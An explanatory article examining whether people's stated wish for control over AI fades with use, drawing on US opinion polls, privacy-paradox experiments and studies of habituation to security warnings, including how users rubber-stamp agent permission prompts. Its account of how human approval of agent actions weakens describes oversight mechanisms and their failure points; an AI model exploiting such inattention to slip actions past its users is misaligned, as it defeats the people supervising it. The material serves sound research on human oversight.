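# Habituation and the erosion of user demands for control over AI systems

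## What people say about control over AI, and how they use it

In habituation, repeated exposure to a stimulus weakens the response to it. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to the worry that people who say they want AI under human control may, after enough ordinary use, stop doing the things that keep it there. This matters because many AI products rely on consent-based oversight. The term covers any arrangement that treats a user's agreement or approval as the safeguard against harmful AI behaviour, and approval is a poor safeguard when users give it without looking. Habit is only one possible explanation for a gap between what people say and what they do, and the gap itself needs careful examination first. The figures here come from the United States, where several pollsters have tracked both opinion and use.

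### Concern and use since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The share who feel more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Meanwhile, the share of adults who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About a quarter of adults now use one every day.

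The chatbot question changed between those two readings. In 2024 interviewers asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, "Have you ever used" one, and the 28% who had heard nothing were counted as non-users. In 2026 they asked everyone, "Do you ever use" one (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would answer yes to the old question but probably no to the new one, so the change is more likely to understate growth than to exaggerate it. Questions with steadier wording also show growth. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, before any change in wording, and the share who think they interact with AI several times a day or more rose from 22% in February 2024 to 36% two years later.

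Concern about AI and chatbot use both rose, but at different times. Concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's public debut, and then barely changed (51%, 50%, 52%), even as chatbot use grew by 16 points from 2024. Adults under 30 are the exception. Their concern kept rising, from 39% in 2024 to 47% and then 55%, although they are also the age group with the most chatbot users (66%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity were reducing the concern people express about AI.

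Other pollsters broadly agree. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that use is increasing while opinion worsens. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of adults who have used at least one major AI tool rises from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, though that survey drew on volunteers from online panels rather than a random sample. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exception. It finds that the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in late winter 2026 to 21% that summer. This change over four months may mean little, but it is a reason not to assume an unbroken rise in use.

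People can be concerned about AI because of jobs or electricity bills without thinking about control. Two sets of questions come closer to measuring what people think about control. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans, which is rare in American polling.

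Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that in June 2025, 61% of US adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, up from 55% the year before. Only 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were not sure. A majority (57%) thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Lack of expertise does not seem to explain the wish for more control, since Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) reports that AI experts largely share it.

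### Voiced demand and exercised control

These answers are all part of the voiced demand for control, which is what people say, in surveys or in politics, about how much control humans should keep over AI. Exercised control is what people do to keep it. They can decline to use a system, limit what they delegate to it, check its work, refuse a request, interrupt it, or opt out.

What people say about control over AI and how they use it can change independently for ordinary reasons. The AP-NORC question concerned the government, and a citizen who wants strict inspection of restaurants may still eat out every week. Some people also see no control they could exercise. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

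Exercised control has three levels: whether to use AI, what to delegate to it, and how closely to supervise each action.

Half of US adults (51%) never use a chatbot, but many of them are not refusing to. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked these non-users about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how for 29%; people could name several. The 51% therefore includes both people who exercise control by staying away to protect their data and people who just have no use for a chatbot. Using AI is not a reliable sign of choice either. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results, often without having looked for one, and 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job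 requires AI.

People who use AI also choose what to use it for. Among the chatbot users in Pew's February 2026 survey, 86% searched for information with one and 42% sought medical advice, while 20% turned to one for emotional support and 8% for companionship. These differences could reflect restraint, or only that everybody needs information and fewer people want a machine for company. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let an AI system decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier slot for medical treatment. Because those decisions belong to institutions such as employers, banks and parole boards, the answers show what respondents want from others who delegate to AI, but don't show what respondents delegate themselves.

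Close supervision becomes an issue with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. A permission prompt is an agent's request for the user's approval before it takes an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical example. When a programmer asks it to repair a faulty program, it reads the code, chooses a command to run, and waits for the programmer to approve or refuse the command. It then continues until the next action that needs permission. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In the newer automatic mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user.

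National surveys hardly cover control at this level. When Pew Research Center asked people in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named agents. People who want AI under human control are therefore mostly picturing something other than agents, the systems whose users click through permission prompts.

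### Why national totals cannot show that anyone is inconsistent

Some Americans fear AI and use it anyway, but the totals of 52% and 49% do not establish how many.

If 52 of 100 adults are more concerned than excited and 49 use chatbots, at least one person must be in both groups, because 52 and 49 add up to 101. At most 49 people are in both, which happens if every chatbot user is concerned. In general, if C per cent of a population are concerned and U per cent use AI, the overlap is at least C + U − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of C and U. The table shows the minimum overlap, the overlap if concern and use are unrelated, and the maximum.

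| Per 100 adults | Smallest overlap | Concern and use unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, uses chatbots | 1 | 25 | 49 |
| Concerned, does not use them | 51 | 27 | 3 |
| Not concerned, uses chatbots | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| Not concerned, does not use them | 0 | 24 | 48 |

Both columns fit Pew's totals exactly. In the left-hand column, people act on their feelings almost perfectly, since 51 of the 52 concerned adults stay away from chatbots and everyone else uses them. In the right-hand column, nearly all the concerned adults use chatbots and none of the unconcerned do. The growth in use since 2024 does not show which column is closer to the truth, because almost all the new users could have come from the half of the population that was not especially concerned. Even the minimum of one concerned user is uncertain, because the 52% and the 49% come from separate surveys four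 months apart, each with its own sampling error.

The minimum overlap between people who are concerned about AI and people who use it rises as the two percentages add up to more. Among adults under 30, 55% were concerned and 66% used chatbots, so at least 21% must have done both, provided use did not fall between February and June. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) cites a single survey from December 2025 in which 70% were concerned about increased AI use and 77% used AI, so at least 47% did both. Navigator's 70% is not comparable with Pew's 52%, because its question did not offer Pew's choice between concern and excitement. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging. Still, the left-hand column cannot be right for the country as a whole, and the Rutgers survey, which measured the overlap directly, found that 48% of daily users were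 worried about AI.

People can want more control over AI and still accept a little help from it without contradicting themselves. In Pew's 2025 survey, 61% of adults wanted more control over AI in their lives, and 73% were willing to let AI help them with daily tasks at least a little, so at least 34% must hold both positions. Only 13% were willing to accept a lot of help. A real inconsistency would be more like a programmer saying that a person should read every command before an agent runs it, then approving a day's worth of commands unread.

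### What data would settle it

To find out whether stated concern guides behaviour, a researcher would need to measure both in the same people, so that the cells of the table are counted rather than estimated. The questions would also have to ask about the specific behaviour being recorded. People's general feelings about AI in society are a poor predictor of whether they will let an agent delete a file, so a mismatch between the two would prove very little. A better study would ask people how closely they want to supervise an agent's file deletions and then record what they do when the approval prompt appears.

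The measurements would also have to be repeated over time. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Worry may keep people from using AI, using it may reduce their worry, or a third factor, such as the kind of work they do, may affect both. Data from a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

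Annenberg's design partly does this, because 1,241 of its respondents answered in both February–March and June–July 2026. The published results show why following individuals matters. Between the two waves, the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253, and the share of non-users expecting harm rose from 46% to 54%. Worried users may have quit, or existing non-users may have become more pessimistic. With groups this small, chance could also account for much of the difference. Annenberg reports how far the whole panel's opinions shifted, but not whether the people who changed their use of AI were the ones who changed their opinions. The survey also asks about AI's effect on the country and how often people use AI, not about control or supervision.

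Five explanations could account for any gap that better data reveals between what people say about control and how they use it, and more than one may apply to the same person. On the true-preference account, people's behaviour shows that they value what AI does for them more than the control they give up, whatever they tell pollsters. On the habituation account, people paid attention at first, but each harmless repetition of a request dulled their response to the next. On the resignation account, people still want control but believe that nothing they do will secure it. On the bounded-rationality account, people have limited time, information and ability to process it, so they take shortcuts and may approve what they would have refused on reflection. Earned trust is the most reassuring explanation, because it means that users check less after a system has served them well. Their trust is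 calibrated if their reliance rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

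## The privacy paradox and the dispute over whether it exists

Few researchers have yet compared what people say about control over AI with what the same people do. Privacy researchers have made this kind of comparison for about 25 years. Many report that people say they care about privacy but readily give away personal data, a gap known as the privacy paradox. Others argue that there is no paradox. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what we can infer about people's values from their choices. The question about values would arise for AI even if the data were perfect.

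### Experiments in which people gave their data away

In December 2000, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt opened an online shop at Humboldt University in Berlin for their study *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (2001). The 206 volunteers, nearly all students, answered a questionnaire about privacy and then shopped for a camera or a winter jacket with their own money and a chance of a 60% discount. An animated shopping assistant called Luci offered to ask them up to 56 questions and recommend products. Some questions helped with the choice, such as how strong a zoom the camera needed, while others had little to do with it, such as how photogenic the shoppers considered themselves. Before they started, 118 of the shoppers signed a statement warning that their data would go to an anonymous organisation and that nobody knew how it would use the data.

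The 171 shoppers in the final analysis answered about 86% of Luci's questions. The response rate of the group with the strongest privacy concerns, whom the researchers called privacy fundamentalists, was only 10 percentage points lower than that of the least concerned group. The harsh statement made no measurable difference to what people told Luci. Spiekermann later recalled in the newspaper *Der Standard* that she had been sure the statement would make shoppers more cautious.

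*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) traces the usual name for the gap to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. The three researchers asked students which personal details they would be willing to give a company. Weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked the same students for those details, and they gave away more than they had said they would. The Berlin questionnaire had covered fairly broad attitudes, but this study compared what students said and did about the same pieces of information. A related paper, *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior* (Norberg and Horne, 2007), describes people who dislike providing personal information and then disclose that same information for no apparent benefit.

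*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known field experiment, whose results first circulated in 2017. Thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were choosing digital wallets. The researchers asked them for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The pizza sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs between wallets did not stop them from choosing against their own stated preferences. The pizza result is weaker evidence about how much students valued their own privacy, because any unwanted email would have gone to their friends.

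Other researchers have tried to measure how much money privacy is worth to people. In a German experiment that Solove describes, people bought DVDs from one of two otherwise identical online shops. One was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for year of birth and favourite colour. Although 75% of the participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, nearly all of them bought from the cheaper shop. When the researchers made the prices equal, buyers showed no preference for the shop with the less intrusive questions. Kokolakis (2017), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, cites a finding that internet users value their browsing history at about 7 euros. Gmail users rated automated scanning of their email at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay for a service without it, and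 those who would pay offered a median of $15 a year.

These results support what Solove calls the behaviour valuation argument, which holds that people's behaviour is a better guide to how much they value privacy than what they say. A survey respondent can ask for more privacy without giving anything up, but a shopper has to give up a euro to get it, so the shopper's choice is better evidence of how much they value it. On this view, people can be sincere when they tell pollsters they value privacy and still value it less than a cheaper DVD. Regulators who act on survey answers will then force people to give up things they value more in exchange for extra privacy. Applied to AI, this is the true-preference account of why people ask for control and then don't exercise it.

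### Why a choice may not reveal a preference

Changes that have nothing to do with privacy can greatly affect people's privacy choices, which suggests that behaviour does not reliably reveal how much people value their privacy. Athey and colleagues listed the wallets in a random order and found that the order influenced which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reviews an experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein in which people chose between a $10 gift card and a $12 card with less privacy. The share who took the $12 card was 57.8% when the $10 card was listed first and 73.3% when the $12 card was first.

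The price also depends on who holds the data at the start. In the same research, people asked for more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the ratio is typically about three. A regulator measuring how much these people value privacy would get a low figure by asking what they would pay for it and a high one by asking what they would accept to give it up, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

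A more careful version of the revealed-preference view is the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. If B is the benefit, p is the chance of harm and H is how bad the harm would be, a person discloses when B is greater than p × H. Someone with a high H will still disclose if B is large enough or p is small enough, so sharing data is consistent with caring a great deal about privacy. Survey research gives the theory some support. On Facebook, for example, the benefits people expected from sharing were a better predictor of how much they shared than their privacy concerns were.

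The calculus becomes circular if we infer the benefit from the choice, since every disclosure then proves that the benefit was large enough. Researchers have to measure expected benefits separately to test the calculus. The calculus also assumes that people have some idea of p, but someone who gives a shop their date of birth can't know which companies will eventually hold it or what they will combine it with.

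Cofone argues that this uncertainty explains much of the behaviour that other researchers attribute to temptation, the pull of an immediate reward. He tested the two explanations on 357 people. Each could take a $7 Starbucks voucher and let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or take a $5 voucher and stay private. They could also wait a week, learn more about the website and then decide. All the vouchers arrived on the same date. Cofone reasoned that people who feared temptation would pay to commit to privacy early, and that those who felt uncertain would pay to keep their options open. He therefore charged one group $1 for waiting and another $1 for deciding at once.

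| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose publication at once | Waited a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once cost $1 (120) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people mainly wanted flexibility, because so many switched to waiting when an early decision cost them a dollar. But anyone in that group who wanted a bigger voucher also had a reason to wait. The cleaner comparison is between the 17 people who paid to keep their options open and the 12 who paid to lock in privacy, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Another 35 people took $6 and publication at once when they could have had $7 and publication a week later. All they gained by deciding early was being finished with it. Cofone accepts that waiting may be a nuisance, and if people will pay a dollar to avoid one more email,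 many privacy choices may reflect their patience more than their concern for privacy.

The experiment counts against the idea that people put no value on privacy. About a third of those in the no-charge group who decided at once gave up $2 to keep a name and a coffee order off a website.

Solove rejects any inference from people's behaviour to how much they value privacy. He argues that people who say they value privacy are expressing a general view, whereas handing over data is a decision about the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient for a particular reward. A person who tells a bookshop her address has judged that the bookshop will probably do her no harm. That doesn't show how much she values privacy in general, just as one decision to cross a road doesn't show how much someone values their life. Nor has she given up all her privacy, since she may still expect the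 bookshop to keep the address secure and not sell it to a stranger. Martin makes a related point in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, arguing that if people don't lose their privacy at the moment of disclosure, then those who disclose things online and still expect privacy are not behaving paradoxically.

Solove agrees that biases and manipulative design distort people's behaviour, but he thinks that even a perfectly rational person would manage her privacy badly, because there are too many organisations to assess and she can't learn enough about any of them. He would rather have the law regulate how companies use and transfer data than give people more settings to manage.

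His argument works well against anyone who treats the sale of a browsing history for 7 euros as the value of privacy, but less well against Norberg and her co-authors, whose student participants misjudged what they would do with the same details. It also means that defenders of privacy cannot use particular choices to show that people value privacy highly. They have to rely on surveys or on a moral argument about what privacy is for.

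### How well concern predicts behaviour

People can act on their privacy concern in two senses. They can disclose little, or they can disclose less than unconcerned people do. The Berlin shoppers failed the first test badly but did much better on the second than the paper's reputation suggests. The researchers' own figures show this when we combine the shoppers who signed the mild and the harsh privacy statements.

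| Stated attitude | Shoppers | Gave home address | Highest level of disclosure to Luci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 64% | 100% |
| Worried about profiling | 45 | 36% | 78% |
| Worried about identification | 34 | 24% | 97% |
| Privacy fundamentalists | 50 | 26% | 78% |

Before the conversation began, Luci's introductory page invited shoppers to leave a home address but gave no reason for asking. The least concerned shoppers were more than twice as likely to do so as the fundamentalists. People who worried about being identified were the least likely to give an address, but nearly all of them then talked freely about their tastes. Those who worried about profiling were more willing to give an address and more guarded in conversation. The groups are small, but attitudes and behaviour do appear to have been related. Still, it is surprising that a quarter of the fundamentalists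 gave an address to a shop that had no use for it.

The pattern fits what psychologists call the principle of compatibility, which holds that an attitude predicts an act best when the two match in action, target, context and time. The question "How concerned are you about your online privacy?" specifies almost none of these, so the answer is a poor guide to whether someone will use their real name on a particular website this afternoon. Many early studies of the paradox made this kind of comparison and attributed the weak relationship they found to the participants rather than to the mismatch.

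General attitudes also do better at predicting a run of behaviour than a single act, because any one act depends on mood, hurry and a hundred other things that tend to average out. Suppose that each of k acts has a correlation of r with an attitude, and that any two of the acts have a correlation of q with each other. The correlation between the attitude and the total is then

k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)q).

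If an attitude has a correlation of 0.1 with each of ten acts, and the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the attitude has a correlation of about 0.23 with their total. A researcher would probably report a paradox after recording one act but might not after recording all ten.

The larger reviews find similarly modest relationships. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 166 studies, Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar found that people with greater privacy concerns shared less information and took more protective measures, but that concern was not associated with whether people used social media. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media*, describe the effects in that review and a later one as small. They also report that Masur, who ran the same analysis with many different measures, found that specific concerns about personalisation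 were a better predictor of how much people shared than general concerns about being recorded online.

Wang and colleagues ran one of the newest tests, a survey of 1,398 American social media users that matched questions about each concern with questions about protection against the same group. People more concerned about other users tended to take more measures against them, such as limiting who can see a post. People more concerned about companies and governments likewise tended to take more measures against those institutions. The standardised effects were 0.22 and 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both concern and protection followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would mean that about 58 of every 100 people with above-average concern protected themselves more than average, compared with about 42 of every 100 with below-average concern.

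That difference is real, but a great many worried people still do less than average to protect themselves. The difference may also be overstated, because participants reported their own behaviour, and someone who has just expressed alarm about advertisers may not want to admit to doing nothing about them. Recorded behaviour can mislead too. Lancelot Miltgen and Smith (2019), in *Falsifying and Withholding*, point out that people often give false information, so a researcher who counts completed forms may count lies as disclosures. In Berlin, for example, Luci's logs could not show whether anyone's home address was real.

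A one-off survey can't rule out that worried people share less because of something else about them, such as their temperament. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte therefore surveyed a sample of Germans three times, six months apart. They found that people who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less information, and that individuals shared slightly less when they were more concerned than usual. Education or temperament can't easily explain the second result, because both stay much the same from one wave to the next. But greater concern in one wave did not lead to less sharing six months later, so the study does not establish that concern caused people to share less. Something else, such as a news story about a data leak, could have changed both at once.

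The claim that privacy concern has nothing to do with behaviour is therefore wrong, at least for social media and similar services. But some gaps remain even when studies compare specific attitudes with the corresponding acts. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, list studies in which such attitudes failed to predict behaviour, including one on app privacy and app downloads. They think much of the dispute is about the meaning of "paradox". Solove and those who agree with him take it to mean a real contradiction, and conclude that there is no paradox because the behaviour has good explanations. Others use the word for something that merely looks contradictory, even after it has been explained. Colnago and colleagues say the gaps are well established either way.

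### When behaviour changes what people say

Colnago and colleagues found signs that people's behaviour may influence their concern about privacy, whereas the assumption so far has been that concern comes first. They found these signs when they looked for the opposite of the privacy paradox, in which people sound dismissive about privacy but take steps to protect it.

The researchers first asked 60 Americans how they protected their privacy and used the answers to list 77 behaviours, ranging from blocking trackers to lowering one's voice. Participants in another group each said how often they did ten of these things, and 73 of them returned three days later to answer questions about their attitudes. Of these, 71% showed at least one mismatch between a dismissive statement and a protective act, which is a lenient test because one of each was enough. Some participants had acted mainly for reasons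 other than privacy, such as keeping a second email address to stay organised. When the researchers left out such acts, the share of people with a mismatch between an act and the specific worry that went with it fell from 45% to 21%.

When the researchers asked people to explain their general mismatches, the most common reason (43%) was that the protective act had reduced their concern. One participant did not worry about strangers seeing personal information because the privacy settings already kept them out. A survey would count this person as unconcerned, and a naive analyst would then see the careful settings as a puzzle. If this is common, surveys will understate how much concern influences behaviour, because people who acted on their concern no longer report it.

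*The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, suggests that people may develop privacy concerns as a by-product of using digital services. The study looked at Alipay, the Chinese payment app, which hosts small programs from other companies and lets users decide whether to share their data with each one. The researchers matched users' survey answers to records of these decisions and found no relationship between how concerned people said they were and how many programs they had authorised. This looks like the privacy paradox, but the users with stronger concerns also tended to benefit more from the programs. Concern could grow with use because someone who uses many programs sees more requests for data and has more occasions to wonder where the data go.

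If that is right, opposite effects can cancel out in the totals. For example, a light user with few worries might receive ten requests for data and grant nine. A heavy user who worries a good deal might receive eighteen and refuse half, which also leaves nine granted. A researcher who counted only authorisations would see no difference between them, although the worried user refused 50% of requests and the other user refused 10%.

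Chen and colleagues can't rule out that some third factor, such as familiarity with technology, produces both the worry and the use. Still, their explanation fits Pew's finding that adults under 30 are the age group with the most chatbot users and have also grown more concerned about AI. Some frequent users may be worried because they have seen more of AI, so rising concern among them need not mean that they are ignoring their own views.

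### From disclosing data to supervising an agent

The lessons about measurement apply fairly directly to AI. Researchers should match the question to the act and look at more than one act. A user's record over a week should reveal more than a single approval, and it should include the requests that the user refused or never allowed the agent to make. Researchers should also ask what protections were already in place. A programmer who lets an agent work only on a copy of the files may be right to approve everything and to say that she isn't worried.

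The privacy calculus, in which a person weighs a benefit against a risk and then decides, applies less well to supervising AI agents. It often fits disclosure because disclosure is usually a single act. A shopper who types in an address has nothing more to decide, even if the consequences last for years. Supervision is a continuing task. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and its user can give up control without deciding to, by no longer reading the requests. Approvals given without any weighing are not evidence of how the user weighs benefit against risk.

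Checking an AI agent also differs from protecting personal data in what it requires and how much feedback people get. The German DVD buyers could have protected their data for one euro. A programmer who checks every command spends time the agent was supposed to save, and the more work she delegates, the more time checking takes. But she has a better chance of learning from experience. She usually notices when an agent breaks her program, so if she checks less after a month without trouble, she may have learned something about the agent. People rarely find out what happened to details like their date of birth, so a shopper who has given out an address for years without apparent harm has learned very little about where it went.

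The Berlin experiment is still the privacy study that most resembles supervising an agent, because Luci asked shoppers one question after another. Shoppers who worried about profiling interrupted the conversation more often than the others, apparently to check whether their answers were improving the recommendations, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They still answered about as many questions as the shoppers who worried about identification. People's stated concerns were much more clearly related to whether they gave their home address, which Luci requested once, before the conversation started. This may be only because an address is more sensitive than an opinion about jackets. But people may also find it easier to act on a concern when they face a single, separate decision than when they are forty questions into a pleasant conversation.

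## How habituation weakens attention to requests for approval

A shopper forty questions into a conversation, or a programmer forty permission prompts into an afternoon, may have stopped noticing that each request is a decision. The habituation account is appealing because it assumes only that the programmer has seen much the same request many times. Her attention to it then falls whether she wants it to or not. She doesn't have to be a hypocrite, to have given up, or to have concluded that her agent is reliable. Her opinions need not change, so she would still tell a pollster that she wants human control. If this is right, adding prompts to give users more control can backfire, because each extra prompt makes users less likely to read the others.

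### What psychologists mean by habituation

Thompson and Spencer drew up the standard list of habituation's features in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009. *Habituation to pain*, a 2023 review, gives the revised definition: a decline in a behavioural response that comes from repeated stimulation, and that tired senses or muscles do not explain. According to Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a summary of the 1966 list, the decline is usually exponential. If R₀ is the first response and R∞ the level at which it settles, the response after n repetitions is

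R∞ + (R₀ − R∞) × e^(−kn),

where a larger k means faster habituation. Most of the loss comes early. With k at 0.5, for instance, more than three quarters of it has happened after three repetitions.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) describes the ten features of habituation on the 2009 list. The response recovers at least partly if the stimulus is absent for a while, but after several rounds of decline and recovery it weakens faster or further. It also weakens sooner when the stimulus is frequent or weak. Some of the decline can last for days or weeks.

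Habituation generalises, so someone who has stopped reacting to one stimulus will react less to similar ones. It is also partly specific to the stimulus, so a sufficiently different one gets a fresh response. A new prompt therefore receives more attention the less it resembles the old ones. An unrelated interruption, such as a loud noise, can also revive the response to the original stimulus. This effect, called dishabituation, weakens if the interruption is repeated.

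Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can also be tied to the place where it developed. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* describes a model in which this explains why recovery is only partial. Part of the decline fades with time, but familiar surroundings bring back the rest. On that model, a programmer who returns to the same screen on Monday will be more alert than she was on Friday evening, but less alert than on her first day.

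A permission prompt has most of the properties that speed up habituation. It appears often, in the same window and layout, and is rarely startling. But other processes can also make people careless about prompts, and those processes call for different remedies.

In principle, fatigue is the easiest mechanism to distinguish from habituation, because a tired programmer responds less to everything, while a habituated one pays attention again when something different appears. The common phrase "approval fatigue" blurs this distinction. It is best understood to mean that people answer permission prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows, whatever the mechanism.

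People may also learn that a warning is usually false. This learning depends on what happens after the warning, whereas habituation needs only repetition. Someone who has learned that her smoke alarm goes off whenever she makes toast has good reason to ignore it at breakfast, and she will still have that reason after a week's holiday or if the alarm's tone changes.

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by the person supposed to watch it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude from a review of earlier studies that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A programmer who answers email while her agent works is in this position, even if she has seen only three prompts all day. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and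 novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They link it to automation bias, in which people who rely on an imperfect decision aid miss problems it fails to flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Doing less other work while the agent runs should help a complacent programmer more than a habituated one.

### Security warnings in the scanner and on the phone

The best evidence that repetition weakens attention to on-screen requests comes from research on computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track people's brain activity as they viewed repeated warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling, much as the exponential curve predicts. "Polymorphic" warnings, which change their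 appearance, held people's attention better.

That study could not show what happens after a night's sleep. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore scanned 15 young adults at the same time each day for five days and tracked their eye movements. The participants looked at 260 images a day, each for three seconds, and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty warnings looked the same every time, while another twenty varied, with a red background, a warning symbol, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also added new pictures of ordinary software every day to check for fatigue, since a tired participant would respond less to those too.

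Attention to the warnings fell within each day and across the week. People's eyes paused an average of 9.1 times on a warning on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. With each further viewing on the same day, the number of pauses fell by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. After a night's rest, the number rose by an average of 0.37, slightly more than the drop from one further viewing of an unchanging warning.

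Participants in the scanner were not asked to approve anything, and people who recognise a warning at a glance may still make the right decision about it. To test whether they do, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones for three weeks. Every weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. All the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they began.

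At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw the same warning design every time rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than a person would see in an afternoon of supervising an agent. In both groups, the list of permissions varied from app to app, so the students with the unchanging design were getting used to how the warnings looked even though they still needed to read the contents. An agent's permission prompts also keep the same design while showing a different command each time.

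In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 0.97. The average student saw 71 warnings, which would reduce the odds of rejection for someone in the unchanging group from about 8 to 1 in favour to nearly even. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejection roughly doubled. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the rest, because the researchers used one-sided tests, and the result would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

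Another possible explanation is that the students learned the warnings were empty, since no one's photos disappeared. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups. Harmless experience therefore cannot by itself explain why one group slipped by 32 points and the other by 11, but it could account for the 11 points they have in common, as could boredom with a three-week task.

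At the end, the researchers asked the students to rate their concern about each permission from 1 to 7. The risky permissions averaged 6.03 and the safe ones 1.97, even though the same students had been letting through a growing share of apps with the risky permissions. The researchers did not ask at the start, so concern may have fallen during the study, but by no more than about one point. Unlike much privacy research, the study measured attitudes toward the same permissions that the students were deciding on. Among the warning studies, it comes about as close as any to showing that people exercise less control while still expressing a strong demand for it.

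### Learning to accept in one place and accepting in another

If habituation generalises, people may pay little attention to a new request because it resembles earlier ones. Several laboratory studies that Vance and colleagues review fit this idea. In one by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. Sunshine and colleagues observed that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, participants answered a rapid series of identical dialogs, and only 14% noticed at once when the message changed.

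Given that last result, people may not read new wording in a familiar box, so a designer who wants their attention back has to change something they see before they start reading.

*Trained to accept* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), the largest experiment on this question, tested different versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made clear the decision was voluntary reduced the rate of consent, although research in social psychology suggests that people are more likely to agree to a polite request. Users accepted the dialog more often the more it resembled the licence agreements that people must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to click "accept" on anything similar, and a polite request looked different enough to make some of them stop and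 choose.

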